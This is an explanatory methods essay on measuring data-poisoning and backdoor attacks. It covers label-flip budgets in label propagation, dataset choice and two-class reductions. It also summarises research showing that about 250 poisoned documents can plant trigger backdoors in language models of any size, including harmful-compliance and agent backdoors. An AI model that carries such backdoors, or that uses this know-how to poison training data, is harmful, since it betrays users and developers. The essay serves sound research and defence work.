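Liu and colleagues report an error of about 50% on two MNIST digits after flipping 2 of 50 known labels, or 4%. When Franci and colleagues flipped 5% of 650 known labels, the transductive error was 3.04% under the greedy attack, 5.41% under the probabilistic attack and 16.22% under their own. The percentages of labels flipped are similar but the errors are very different, so the percentage alone doesn't show how much damage to expect.

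Part of the difference is that each of 50 labels stands for about 260 of the 13,007 images, while each of 650 stands for about 20, so a single flip does more harm when labels are scarce. However, the number of flips doesn't explain the results either. With 1,000 known labels, Liu and colleagues needed about five flips to reach an error of around 50% on the digits. Franci and colleagues ran the same greedy attack on the same two digits with 130 of 650 labels flipped, and the error was 3.04%. The likely cause is that Liu and colleagues rescaled the features and chose γ by validation, whereas Franci and colleagues used the default settings of a standard library. An attacker's budget can only be interpreted alongside the settings of the model under attack.

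Within a single setup, a percentage budget can still be a good guide to the damage an attack does. With 650, 1,950 and 3,250 known MNIST labels, Franci and colleagues' influence attack with a 5% budget flipped about 32, 97 and 162 labels and raised the error by 15.0, 15.4 and 16.9 points. With five times as many labels, each one affects about a fifth as many images, so the attacker needs about five times as many flips to do the same damage.

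The total number of images also has to be right. Liu and colleagues give two totals for their digit task, 50,000 and 26,014, which cannot both be right, and probably neither is. The second is exactly twice the 13,007 images that Franci and colleagues count for the digits 1 and 7. It also exceeds the number of 1s and 7s in MNIST, which is only 15,170 even with Franci and colleagues' 2,163 test images included. The 50,000 most probably refers to the same task, since the paper has no other two-class MNIST task. It may be a figure for all ten digits, since researchers often train on 50,000 of MNIST's 60,000 training images and hold back the rest. With 13,007 images, the two flipped labels are 0.015% of the data, almost four times the share implied by the abstract. Their share of the known labels is the same whichever total is right, which is another reason to prefer that measure. Writing the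 budget as "2 labels, out of 50 known labels and 13,007 images" would have prevented the confusion.

Testing an attack at several budgets can also show that it is weaker than the best possible attack. An attacker who may flip up to 500 labels can choose to flip only 250, so the damage from the best possible attack never falls as the budget grows. Suya and colleagues prove a similar result, under mild conditions, for attacks that add poisoned examples to the training data of linear classifiers. On CIFAR-10 with 25% of the photographs labelled, the probabilistic attack produced a transductive error of 20.80% with 10% of the labels flipped and 19.20% with 15%. Unless the drop is noise in a five-run average, the attack was not finding the best flips.

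### A near-constant number of poisoned documents

For large language models, the assessment of the poisoning threat depends on whether the attacker's budget is measured as a count or as a percentage of the training data. Developers first pretrain such a model to predict the next token (a word or part of one) in a huge collection of text. In post-training, they use smaller datasets to adjust the model so that it follows instructions and refuses harmful requests. Larger models usually train on more text, so if an attacker had to control a fixed percentage of that text, poisoning would become harder as models grew.

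Souly and colleagues tested this by pretraining models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. Each model saw about 20 tokens per parameter, a ratio that earlier research had found to use computing power efficiently. They also trained the two smallest models on half and on double that amount. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each dataset at random positions. They trained each of the 24 combinations with three random seeds, which made 72 models in total.

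Each poisoned document contained up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and 400 to 900 randomly chosen tokens. The attack succeeded if the finished model wrote gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise. Souly and colleagues measured this with perplexity, which is higher for less predictable text. They compared the perplexity of the model's output with and without the trigger on 300 prompts and counted an increase of more than 50 as a success.

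With 250 documents, the attack succeeded at every model size, and the perplexity increase exceeded 200 at the end of training. With 100 documents, it failed. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the training data for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the 13-billion-parameter model. Earlier work had assumed an attacker controlling 0.1% of the data. For the largest model, that would be 260 million tokens, or roughly 155,000 such documents.

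The experiment rules out a constant percentage, under which the largest model would have needed about 22 times as many documents as the smallest. It gives weaker evidence that the required number is exactly constant. Souly and colleagues tested no number between 100 and 250, so the minimum could have risen up to 2.5-fold across the range of sizes without changing which runs succeeded. Such a large rise is less likely because the curves of attack strength during training were similar across sizes. Even if the minimum did rise that much and continued to rise at the same rate, a dataset 100 times larger would need only about four times as many documents.

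Two further experiments gave similar results. In the first, Souly and colleagues resumed training Pythia, an open 6.9-billion-parameter model released in 2023, and taught it the switch from English to German. They varied the poisoned share from 0.1% to 5%, and the success rate depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen, although the examples were less efficient when many were packed into each training step. In the second, they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a 2024 model, to obey harmful requests only when a trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on the number of poisoned examples the attack needed.

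### What 2026 work adds

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) accepts the result but concludes that it makes poisoning of training data more plausible without proving that 250 documents could plant a complex behaviour in one of today's leading models. Souly and colleagues' models wrote gibberish, which is far simpler than secretly sending out a user's data, and the largest was much smaller than today's leading models. Souly and colleagues left open whether more complex behaviours need more data, and they found that their pretraining backdoors did not survive post-training.

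*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) provides some evidence on both points for backdoors in AI agents, which carry out tasks using software tools. In one test, poison made up 0.1% of the 100 billion tokens used to pretrain a 4-billion-parameter model. The attack success rate was 0.2% after pretraining, but 22.5% after the first stage of post-training and 20.0% after the last. If the 0.1% refers to tokens, the poison amounted to 100 million tokens, about 240 times as many as in Souly and colleagues' 250 documents, yet the attack was much less reliable. The two studies differ in too many ways to attribute this to the complexity of the behaviour alone, and the agent result comes from a single training run.

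The number of poisoned examples an attack needs does not carry over between tasks either. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* tested several attack scenarios on a language model with 3 billion parameters. Poisoning 1% of the training data meant 100, 133 or 200 examples, depending on the task. On the task where 1% was 100 examples, three scenarios stayed below a success rate of 8% even at 2%, or 200 examples. On another task, 200 examples gave two of those three scenarios success rates above 92%. Souly and colleagues found that the number needed stays nearly constant as clean data grow, for a fixed attack and goal, but this doesn't make 250 a general threshold.

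For attacks that aim to make a model worse in general, the share of poisoned data does seem to matter. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, pretrained language models on data with a controlled share ε of corrupted tokens. They compared each model with a clean one that had the same architecture, amount of data and training schedule. Here perplexity measures how badly a model predicts clean text, and the harm is its relative increase:

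Δ = P_poisoned / P_clean − 1 ≈ C ε^a

Under such a law, a fixed number of poisoned documents does less harm as the amount of clean data grows. If the dataset becomes 20 times larger, the harm falls 20-fold with a = 1 and 400-fold with a = 2.

Halder and colleagues prove that the exponent a would normally be 2 if the training loss changed smoothly with ε. A little poison would shift the model's parameters in proportion to ε, and near a minimum of the loss, a shift of that size raises the loss roughly in proportion to ε². Their experiments instead gave exponents that were not whole numbers and that changed with model size and training time. They suggest that this happens because rare examples carry much of the useful information in text. In a simplified regression model of such data, they find an exponent of q/(q + 2) when the amount of data stays in proportion to the number of features, and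 2 − 2/q when data are plentiful, where a larger q means fewer extreme examples. With q = 4, the exponents are 0.67 and 1.5, so halving the poison would leave 63% or 35% of the damage, respectively. A percentage budget is therefore an incomplete description even for general harm.

The two findings are compatible. Clean text almost never contains the trigger, so adding more of it teaches the model little about how to respond to the trigger. When the attacker wants to damage ordinary performance, every clean example counteracts the poison. However, Halder and colleagues used larger poisoned shares than backdoor studies do, so their law may not hold at 0.00016%.

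### When success rates can be compared

An attack success rate depends on what counts as an attempt and what counts as a success. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* reports both Pass@1 and Pass@32. By the usual definition, Pass@32 counts a prompt as a success if at least one of 32 sampled responses shows the behaviour. If each response independently succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^32, so an attack that works 1% of the time has a Pass@32 of about 28%. The 22.5% above was a Pass@32 rate. The average single-response rate behind it could be as low as 0.8%, if every prompt was equally likely to succeed, or as high as 22.5%, if some prompts always succeeded and the rest never did. It therefore can't be compared directly with another paper's single-response rate.

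Researchers also have to classify each response as a success or a failure. Souly and colleagues could detect a switch to German almost mechanically, but for harmful requests they asked another language model, GPT-4o, to decide whether the response complied. Such judges make mistakes, and their error rates can differ between attacks. Suppose attack A truly succeeds on 40% of prompts and attack B on 45%. If the judge never mistakes a failure for a success, but recognises 95% of A's successes and only 70% of B's because B's responses are garbled, the reported rates are 38% and 31.5%, and the weaker attack appears stronger. Researchers can detect this by having people label a sample of responses from each attack and reporting the judge's errors separately for each.

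A yes-or-no threshold can also hide how strong an effect is. In Souly and colleagues' main experiment, the perplexity increases exceeded 200 against a threshold of 50, so a threshold of 100 would have given the same result. If the increases had clustered around 50, the result would have depended on the threshold, and the full distribution would have been more informative than the success rate.

The training stage at which researchers measure success also matters. Souly and colleagues explain that they could not judge a backdoor for harmful compliance during pretraining, because a model at that stage completes harmful text anyway. They chose gibberish and language switching partly because both can be measured during pretraining. A success rate from the end of pretraining and one from a finished assistant therefore measure different things, even if the trigger, the prompts and the judge are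 identical.

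## Choosing the datasets

Most researchers choose from a short list of public datasets. Results can differ so much from one dataset to another that this choice may matter as much as the attack.

### The usual datasets

| Dataset | Contents | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Greyscale images of handwritten digits, 28 × 28 pixels, ten classes | Colour, backgrounds, large changes in position |
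| Fashion-MNIST | Greyscale images of clothing in the same format | The same |
| CIFAR-10 | Colour photographs, 32 × 32 pixels, ten classes | Fine detail, rare classes |
| RCV1, two-class version | News stories, each described by 47,236 numbers | Word order, most of the original 103 categories |
| SST-2 | Film-review sentences, positive or negative | Long texts, other subjects |
| AG's News | Short news items on four topics | Long texts, overlapping topics |

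Researchers use these datasets partly because they need little computing. Franci and colleagues chose MNIST and CIFAR-10 for this reason and because both were widely used, whereas RCV1's many features greatly slowed their experiments. Comparability with earlier papers is a better reason, and it led them to use the digits 1 and 7, as Liu and colleagues had. If every paper used different data, nobody could tell whether a new attack was stronger or its dataset was easier. *BackdoorBench* (2024) attributes unfair comparisons and even false conclusions to differences in setup. It provides a common testbed with four datasets and four models, and reports results for 11,492 pairings of attacks and defences.

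However, researchers can use other datasets alongside the standard ones and still keep their results comparable, though some use only the standard ones. Khan and Abusaqer (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, used only MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, with 8,000 training and 2,000 test images from each. They wanted a small, reproducible baseline for students and practitioners, and these datasets are reasonable for that. But the two share an image size, a greyscale format and a number of classes, so using both is closer to one test than two. The second dataset added little to the backdoor results, because the attack success rate was between 97% and 100% on both datasets for every model and budget.

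### A review of 183 backdoor defences

The best evidence on which datasets researchers use comes from work on defences. In *SoK* ("systematisation of knowledge"), Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences published from 2018 to 2025, nearly all at nine leading security and AI conferences. Over 73% of the defences were tested on MNIST or CIFAR-10. Only about 20% of the papers used ImageNet-1K, which has more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes.

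The review's conclusion gives the first figure differently, as 73% tested *only* on MNIST or CIFAR-10. That is hard to reconcile with the finding that most defences were tested on three datasets. The weaker version, without "only", is probably right. It is also a milder criticism, because using CIFAR-10 alongside two harder datasets is not a flaw.

Abad and colleagues then ran 15 defences against five attacks on MNIST, CIFAR-100 (similar to CIFAR-10 but with 100 classes) and ImageNet-1K. They also measured each attack without any defence. The table gives the lowest and highest attack success rates, in percent, across four model architectures.

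| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-1K |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets (a visible patch) | 99.9–100 | 97.4–99.3 | 79.7–83.3 |
| Blended (a transparent overlay) | 100 | 37.0–99.5 | 84.7–90.8 |
| WaNet (a slight warping) | 54.4–99.9 | 34.2–47.9 | 47.9–68.1 |
| AdvDoor (an optimised perturbation) | 2.7–5.9 | 95.8–100 | 0–0.1 |
| Narcissus (a pattern added without changing labels) | 0.1–0.2 | 47.2–84.0 | 0.2–1.7 |

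AdvDoor and Narcissus worked on the dataset of medium difficulty but failed on both the easiest and the hardest, so attacks do not always weaken or strengthen steadily as datasets get harder. Researchers would have judged Narcissus harmless if they had tested it only on MNIST, and a serious threat if they had tested it only on CIFAR-100.

Narcissus may have failed on ImageNet-1K more because of its small poisoning budget (the share of training data it can alter) than because the dataset is difficult. It only alters images that already belong to the class the attacker wants the model to output. One class is 1% of the training data in CIFAR-100 but about 0.1% in ImageNet-1K, so on ImageNet-1K the attacker could not reach even 0.5%, the lowest budget used for the other attacks. This explanation doesn't cover MNIST, where each class is about 10% of the data.

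The defences also performed inconsistently across datasets. After the NAD defence, models had 62% to 68% accuracy on clean CIFAR-100 images but 0.1% on ImageNet-1K, the same as random guessing among 1,000 classes. Metasift showed the opposite pattern, with about 71% on ImageNet-1K and 9% to 13% on CIFAR-100. Abad and colleagues ran every defence with its default settings and concede that this probably made several look worse than they are. Some of the reversals may therefore be due to default settings that suited one dataset but not the other.

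Abad and colleagues measure a defence's consistency as the average distance of its attack success rates on different datasets from their mean. For rates of 10%, 30% and 50%, that distance is 13.3 points. The three defences with the best consistency scores were poor. Two reduced clean accuracy on ImageNet-1K to almost nothing, and the third failed to run there. A model that no longer recognises anything is rarely fooled by a trigger, so a consistency score is only meaningful alongside clean accuracy.

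Their guidelines ask researchers to:

- prefer variety to number, with datasets of low, medium and high complexity and models from different families;
- spend equal effort on tuning every method they compare, and check the tuned settings on several datasets;
- report what a defence does when there is no attack;
- repeat the runs and report their spread;
- test against an attacker who knows the defence.

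This is sound advice, but "complexity" covers several properties. MNIST and ImageNet-1K differ in number of images, resolution, colour and number of classes. When an attack fails on one of these datasets, the experiment can't show which difference caused the failure.

### Raw pixels and learned features

Franci and colleagues built their graphs from raw pixels, with 784 values for each digit and 3,072 for each photograph. Modern image classifiers instead use learned features, which are numbers computed from the image by a neural network trained to separate the classes. In graph-based learning, the choice of features determines which images count as similar, and therefore how far a flipped label spreads.

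Pixel distance is a poor guide to similarity when objects move. Suppose an image shows a white vertical line, one pixel wide and 20 pixels tall, on a black background. If the line shifts one pixel to the right, 20 pixels go dark and 20 others light up, so the squared distance from the original is 40. If the line disappears, only 20 pixels change, so the squared distance is 20. With γ = 0.1, the original's weight to the shifted copy is exp(−4) ≈ 0.02, and its weight to the blank image is exp(−2) ≈ 0.14. A graph built from pixels would therefore connect the original about seven times as strongly to the blank image as to the shifted line.

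*Image recognition from raw labels collected without annotators* (2019) describes an effort to remove copies of test photographs from a training set drawn from the same source as CIFAR-10. Some extremely similar photographs were far apart in pixel distance, so the researchers had to inspect candidates by eye.

In Franci and colleagues' results, the features seem to limit accuracy on cats and ships more than the number of labels does. Raising the labelled share from 5% to 25% roughly halved the clean transductive error on MNIST and cut it by about 40% on RCV1, but by less than 10% on CIFAR-10, where it stayed above 17%. Barz and Denzler (2019), in *Do we train on test data?*, trained several neural networks on all ten CIFAR-10 classes and measured errors between 3.6% and 5.9%. Their networks had the advantage of 50,000 labelled images, but separating ten classes is also harder than separating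 two. Accuracy has improved a lot since then. In Abad and colleagues' 2025 experiments, a vision transformer classified 91% of images correctly on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes.

Building the graph from learned features could make the attack more or less effective. For example, suppose that half of 500 labelled images are cats, and that the features make all cats equally similar to one another and leave them unconnected to ships. Each unlabelled cat then receives the average of the 250 known cat labels. With a budget of 20%, the attacker can flip 100 labels. Even if all 100 are cats, the average is (150 − 100)/250 = +0.2, which is still positive, so the transductive error stays at zero. The influence ranking would also give the attacker no useful targets, because no label supplies more than half of any image's influence.

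Now suppose γ is so large that each unlabelled image effectively takes the label of its nearest labelled neighbour. Flipping 100 of the 500 labels at random would then corrupt about 20% of the inferred labels, and an attacker who chose influential labels would corrupt more. Real features lie somewhere between the two cases, so the attack could have almost no effect on a system with learned features, or a large one. Franci and colleagues did not test this. Their cat-and-ship result is good evidence about label propagation on pixels, but it doesn't show how well the attack works on systems that propagate labels over a neural network's features.

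Defenders can also inspect a model's learned features for signs of poisoning. In *A Unified Evaluation of Textual Backdoor Learning*, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2022) trained BERT, a language model from 2018, on sentences from SST-2, some of which contained a trigger. The poisoned sentences formed a separate cluster in the model's final layer of features. Their defence keeps only the largest cluster for each label and retrains the model. It reduced one attack's success rate from 100% to 15.9%, close to the 12.3% they got by removing exactly the poisoned sentences. Flipped labels might be harder to find this way because the inputs are unchanged. Even so, an experiment on raw pixels leaves out defences of this kind, which a victim could use.

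### Near-duplicate images in CIFAR

Both CIFAR datasets come from Tiny Images, a collection of about 80 million pictures gathered automatically from image searches. The same photograph can therefore appear twice with a different crop or colour balance. If one copy is in the training set and the other in the test set, a model can classify the test image correctly by memorising the training copy.

Barz and Denzler looked for such pairs by training a network, finding each test image's nearest training image in the network's features, and checking the closest pairs by hand. They found that 3.3% of CIFAR-10 test images and 10% of CIFAR-100 test images had duplicates, most of them altered copies of the same shot. A few of the duplicates were within the test set. The count depends on how a duplicate is defined. Barz and Denzler note that another team had put the CIFAR-10 figure at 8%. *Datamodels*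 (2022), which asked annotators to pick out images of the exact same object, also uses a slightly different definition.

Replacing the duplicate test images with new pictures from Tiny Images raised the average error of six networks by 0.41 points on CIFAR-10 and by 2.73 points on CIFAR-100. The ranking of the networks stayed the same on CIFAR-100. On CIFAR-10, only two networks swapped places, and they had been 0.01 points apart. Duplicates therefore distort the error rate more than they distort comparisons between models.

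The duplicates probably have very little effect on the main example's inductive error. Barz and Denzler list 11 for cats and 17 for ships, so at most 28 of the 2,000 test images are duplicates. Franci and colleagues' random forest had a clean error of 15.5% to 19%. Even if it classified all 28 correctly from memory, replacing them with new images would have added only about five mistakes, or a quarter of a percentage point. A test set of frogs and automobiles would have about four times as many duplicates.

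Duplicates within the training set can distort the transductive error, because researchers measure it on the training images themselves. Barz and Denzler did not search for these duplicates, because such duplicates don't affect comparisons between ordinary classifiers. In a graph, though, an unlabelled image with a labelled duplicate takes its label almost entirely from that duplicate if the features place the two close together. Such pairs lower the clean error and give the attacker easy targets. Researchers who use learned features should search their training data for duplicates before drawing the labelled split, and either label both copies or leave both unlabelled.

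### Text benchmarks for backdoors

Cui and colleagues also compared textual backdoor attacks across datasets. In one experiment, they took two versions of BERT that earlier researchers had released with backdoors planted by the NeuBA and POR attacks. They trained each version further on clean data for four tasks, as an unsuspecting user would, and then tested whether the triggers still worked. The table shows the attack success rates, averaged over five runs.

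| Dataset | Task | Training texts | Average length (words) | NeuBA (%) | POR (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | Film-review sentiment | 6,920 | 19 | 73.4 | 69.0 |
| HSOL | Hate speech | 5,823 | 14 | 79.8 | 11.2 |
| AG's News | News topics | 108,000 | 38 | 2.1 | 1.3 |
| Lingspam | Spam | 2,604 | 695 | 1.0 | 0.2 |

If the attacks had been tested only on SST-2, both would have looked dangerous and about equally strong. Cui and colleagues attribute the failures on AG's News to its size and those on Lingspam to the length of its texts. Both explanations are plausible, but each is based on a single dataset. Size can't explain the failures on Lingspam, the smallest of the four datasets, and AG's News also differs from the others in having four classes instead of two.

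A second experiment comes closer to isolating the cause because it keeps the task the same. Cui and colleagues planted backdoors with six attacks in models trained on SST-2, then trained the models further on clean reviews from IMDB, another set of film reviews labelled by sentiment. Before the extra training, the attacks succeeded 90% to 100% of the time. Afterwards, three succeeded at most 20% of the time, while the other three kept rates of 61%, 77% and 93%. When the backdoors were planted on IMDB and the further training used SST-2, all six attacks kept success rates of at least 70%. IMDB has about three times as many training texts as SST-2, and its texts are 12 times as long, so the experiment still doesn't separate the effect of dataset size from that of text length. Cutting the IMDB reviews to 19 words would separate them.

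SST-2 has a further weakness as a test of backdoors. When Cui and colleagues added triggers to the inputs of a model trained on clean data, the model gave the attacker's chosen label about 20% of the time. Some of these outputs are ordinary mistakes, and others may occur because inserting or rewriting text changes the apparent sentiment. Readers should judge attack success rates on SST-2 against that 20%.

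The models in this research have since changed more than the datasets. *DUP* (2025), a defence for language models, uses SST-2, Yelp reviews and AG's News, which it calls a "diverse and challenging benchmark", although two of the three are two-class sentiment tasks. SST-2 dates from 2013 and AG's News from 2015. *CSO-LLM* (2026) uses SST-2 and seven of the ten topics in Yahoo! Answers. *BadTemplate* (2026) uses SST-2 and AG's News together with text messages, product descriptions and a 14-class set of encyclopedia entries. *Stealthy Backdoor Attacks against LLMs Based on Natural Style Triggers* (2026) combines AG's News and another classification task with two text-generation tasks. The generation tasks are important because people mostly use large language models to write text, and a classification benchmark can't show what a backdoor does to a long answer.

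Testing on many more datasets is feasible. *The Ripple Effect* (2025), which studies the side effects of backdoors on tasks the attacker never considered, uses 16 text datasets, including medical texts, disaster tweets, environmental claims and fake news. That range suits a claim about tasks in general, but a claim about film reviews alone wouldn't need it.

### Whether standard datasets show trends

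Franci and colleagues describe MNIST and CIFAR-10 as a good baseline for observing "key trends", arguing that general patterns will carry over to other data even if the exact numbers don't. Some patterns did hold across all three of their own datasets. Under their influence attack, for example, the transductive error rose with the attacker's budget, whatever the share of labelled points.

Other patterns did not hold across datasets. A larger budget helped the greedy attack on RCV1 but not on MNIST. Abad and colleagues found that the choice among three triggers made little difference to how well defences worked on MNIST, but the type of trigger was decisive on CIFAR-100. A trend found on a standard dataset may therefore not hold on other data, and it needs at least one test on data of a different kind. Barz and Denzler's stable rankings give some support to the trends argument, but their replacement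 images came from the same source as the originals and made up only a small part of the test sets.

One standard dataset is enough to show that an attack is possible. If an attack succeeds against label propagation on MNIST, then label propagation is not safe in general, whatever the results on other datasets. An attack's failure on MNIST shows much less, as AdvDoor and Narcissus demonstrate.

### Choosing datasets from the claim

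It is better to choose datasets to fit the claim than to start from the usual list. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) similarly argues that researchers studying evasion attacks should state their specific motivation, because many papers presented tiny changes to images as a security problem without asking whether a real attacker would be limited to them. For a poisoning experiment, this means first writing down the kinds of data, features and models to which the conclusion should apply. Franci and colleagues' image experiments can provide evidence about label propagation on balanced two-class images, using raw pixels. A claim about semi-supervised learning in general would also need experiments with learned features, more classes and other algorithms.

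The next step is to list the properties of the data that could change the result and vary them one at a time. MNIST, CIFAR-10 and RCV1 differ in almost every property, so comparing them shows that the attack's strength varies but not why. Each of the following comparisons would change only one property.

| Comparison | What changes | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Cats and ships as raw pixels, then as learned features | Features | Images, labels, labelled split |
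| 10,000 cats and ships, then 2,500 | Amount of data | Classes, features, share labelled |
| Whole IMDB reviews, then their first 19 words | Text length | Task, number of texts |

The first comparison is the most useful for the main example. It would probably take less than five days, because it would add only one more version of the smallest of three datasets to experiments that took 15 days in total. The researchers should choose γ separately for each set of features, because a value that suits pixel distances may be far too large or small for a network's features.

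Researchers should include at least one dataset on which they expect the attack to fail. If they report only successes, they can't tell whether the attack works for the stated reason or because all the datasets are easy targets. The influence attack is expected to fail on a dataset in which few unlabelled points have a major influencer. Researchers can count these points before they flip any label, write down the prediction, and then run the attack. A failure would support the explanation of why the attack works, while a success would show that the explanation is incomplete. For attacks that add examples to the training data of linear classifiers, the MNIST digits 6 and 9 would be a candidate, since Suya and colleagues found that this pair resists them.

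One dataset should also be standard, so that readers can compare the results with earlier papers. The researchers should report every dataset they tried. If they test an attack on eight datasets and publish only the three on which it worked best, the result describes those three and not the population they named.

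## Reducing a task to two classes

Liu et al. and Franci et al. both reduced their classification tasks to two classes. This changes which errors an attacker can cause, how hard they are to cause and what the error rate means, so a result for one pair of classes may not hold for another.

### Why researchers use two classes

Both papers give simplicity as a reason, and two classes do simplify the mathematics. Liu and colleagues' objective depends on a flip being only a change of sign. With ten classes, the known labels become a table with one row for each labelled point and one column for each class. Each row has a 1 in the column of the point's class and 0 elsewhere. Label propagation multiplies this table by the same matrix K as before and gives each unlabelled point the class with the highest value. The victim's calculation hardly changes, but the attacker now has to choose a new class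 for every flipped label. With 50 labels and at most two flips, the number of possible attacks rises from 1,275 for two classes to 99,675 for ten.

Simplicity is a weaker reason for Franci and colleagues to use two classes, because their influence ranking doesn't use the labels. To attack ten classes, they would only have needed a rule for choosing the new class.

Another reason to use two classes is to save memory. A graph-based method needs a weight for every pair of images, which means about 169 million numbers for the 13,007 MNIST training images of 1s and 7s. All 60,000 training images would need 3.6 billion, or about 29 gigabytes at eight bytes each, on a machine that had 45 gigabytes of memory. However, the size of the graph depends on the number of images, not the number of classes, so 1,300 images of each digit would need about as much memory as the 1s and 7s.

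Finally, Franci and colleagues cite precedent in their discussion of threats to validity. Following precedent makes papers comparable but provides no evidence that the chosen pair of classes is typical.

### How to make two classes out of many

The usual method keeps two classes and discards the rest. A task with k classes has k(k − 1)/2 pairs, which is 45 for the ten MNIST digits and 5,253 for the 103 categories of RCV1. An experiment on one pair of digits therefore covers only one of the 45 possible tasks, and some of the others are much harder.

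Researchers can also set one class against the rest, for example by asking whether a digit is a 3. This keeps all the data and gives only ten possible tasks, but the two classes differ in size. A model that always answers "not a 3" is wrong about 10% of the time, so an attacker could make the model useless for finding 3s while the overall error was only about 10%. Researchers who do this should report the error separately for each class.

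A third method merges the classes into two groups. The two-class version of RCV1 groups corporate with economic news and government with market news. There are 511 ways to divide ten classes into two groups, and the choice affects how hard the task is. The odd digits, for example, have very different shapes, so a simple classifier may struggle to separate them from the even digits.

Putting many classes on one side can also hide a vulnerable pair of classes. Suya and colleagues trained small neural networks that were over 99% accurate on MNIST and about 70% accurate on CIFAR-10. When they measured how well each class was separated from the other nine combined, the two datasets looked similar. When they compared each class with the others one at a time, CIFAR-10 was far less separable, which is consistent with its lower accuracy. They therefore recommend comparing individual pairs, because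 an attacker may concentrate on the most vulnerable one.

### What changes with two classes

A model that guesses at random among ten equally common classes is wrong 90% of the time, but with two classes it is wrong only 50% of the time. If an attack reduces a model with a 5% clean error to guessing, it adds 85 percentage points of error with ten classes and 45 with two. To compare attacks across tasks, researchers can divide the increase in error by the gap between the clean error and the error from guessing. The result is the share of the model's advantage over guessing that the attack removed.

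Reducing a task to two classes also removes a distinction between kinds of error. Muñoz-González, Paudice and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization*, call an attack error-generic if any wrong class will do and error-specific if the attacker wants a particular one. An attacker who wants a car to read a stop sign as a speed limit gains little if the car reads it as a parking sign. With two classes, each input has only one possible wrong class, so the experiment can't show whether the attacker could cause a chosen error.

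Reducing a task to two classes also affects attack success rates, because ordinary mistakes can count as successes. Suppose a clean model misclassifies 10% of the inputs in each class. With two classes, every misclassified input is assigned to the other class, so an attacker targeting that class has a 10% success rate before doing anything. With ten classes and errors spread evenly over the nine wrong ones, the rate is about 1.1%.

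Errors are rarely spread evenly, though. If the model labels 6% of dogs as cats and 4% as one of the other eight classes, the floor for turning dogs into cats is 6%, while the floor for the other eight averages 0.5%. Researchers should therefore measure how often the clean model labels the original class as the target class.

Reducing a task to two classes also changes what a label-flipping budget means. In a balanced ten-class task, an attacker who can flip 5% of all known labels could use the whole budget on cats and ships. Those two classes hold a fifth of the labels, so the attacker could flip 25% of the labels in them. But even if this raised the error on cats and ships from zero to 50%, the overall error would rise by only 10 percentage points. A two-class experiment with a 5% budget therefore understates how much damage the attacker could do to one pair of classes, and it can overstate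 the damage to the whole task.

### An example with three classes

In this example, an unlabelled point's true class is A. Labelled points from class A supply 65% of the influence on it, including 20% from one point whose label the attacker can flip. Labelled points from class B supply 5%, and those from class C supply 30%. The table shows what happens when the attacker flips that label.

| | A | B | C | Inferred class |
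|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the attack | 0.65 | 0.05 | 0.30 | A |
| Label flipped to B | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.30 | A |
| Label flipped to C | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.50 | C |

Flipping the label moves 0.20 from A to another class, which reduces A's lead over that class by 0.40. A leads B by 0.60, so it stays ahead after a flip to B, but it leads C by only 0.35, so a flip to C puts C ahead of A.

If a paper kept only A and B, the flip would leave A ahead by 0.45 to 0.25, and the paper would report that the point is safe. A paper that kept A and C would find that A loses by 0.45 to 0.50 and report harm. The second paper is right here, because an attacker on the full task can choose C.

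Testing on only two classes can also exaggerate an attack's effect. Suppose the influences on another point from class A are 0.35 from A, 0.20 from B and 0.45 from C. The clean three-class model misclassifies this point as C. In a two-class test of A and B, the clean model classifies it correctly, but flipping a label with an influence of 0.10 from A to B makes the model predict B. The attack therefore adds an error in the two-class test but not in the full task.

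Both examples count only direct influence. In label propagation, removing a class could also change the influence that reaches a point through unlabelled points, which could change the balance between the remaining two classes.

The first example also shows a limit of Franci and colleagues' influence ranking. A label that supplies more than half of the influence on a point decides the point's class, however many classes there are and whichever new class the attacker chooses. But the flipped label in the example supplied only 20%, or 21% after removing B, so the damage would not have counted in the ranking. For labels like this one, the attacker's choice of new class determines whether the flip works.

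### Which two-class tasks resist poisoning

Suya and colleagues provide the most detailed study of why some two-class tasks are harder to poison than others. Their attacker knows the clean training data and the learning algorithm, and adds poisoned examples equal to 3% of the training set. These examples must lie in a permitted region. For example, an image's pixel values must all be between 0 and 1. They attacked support vector machines (SVMs) and logistic regression, both linear classifiers. Their four attacks usually did similar amounts of damage on any one dataset, but the damage differed greatly between datasets.

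They explain these differences using each example's score, the weighted sum that a linear classifier computes from its features. The classifier assigns an example to one class if its score is above a cut-off and to the other if it is below. Three quantities then matter:

- the separation, which is the distance between the average scores of the two classes;
- the spread, which is the standard deviation of the scores within the classes;
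- the size of the permitted region, which is the difference between the highest and lowest scores that a poisoned example can have.

The table compares the SVM increases already given with those for logistic regression, and also lists two ratios for the SVM. Filtered Enron is the Enron email dataset without the 3% of examples closest to the cut-off. Higher ratios should mean greater resistance.

| Task | Increase, SVM (points) | Increase, logistic regression (points) | Separation ÷ spread | Separation ÷ region size |
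|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST 1 and 7 | 2.4 | 1.8 | 6.25 | 0.23 |
| MNIST 6 and 9 | 2.7 | 2.3 | 6.92 | 0.24 |
| Adult | 3.2 | 2.5 | 9.65 | 0.33 |
| MNIST 4 and 9 | 6.6 | 5.8 | 4.44 | 0.14 |
| Dogfish | 7.9 | 6.8 | 5.14 | 0.05 |
| Enron | 31.9 | 33.1 | 1.18 | 0.01 |
| Filtered Enron | 33.1 | 33.0 | 1.18 | 0.01 |

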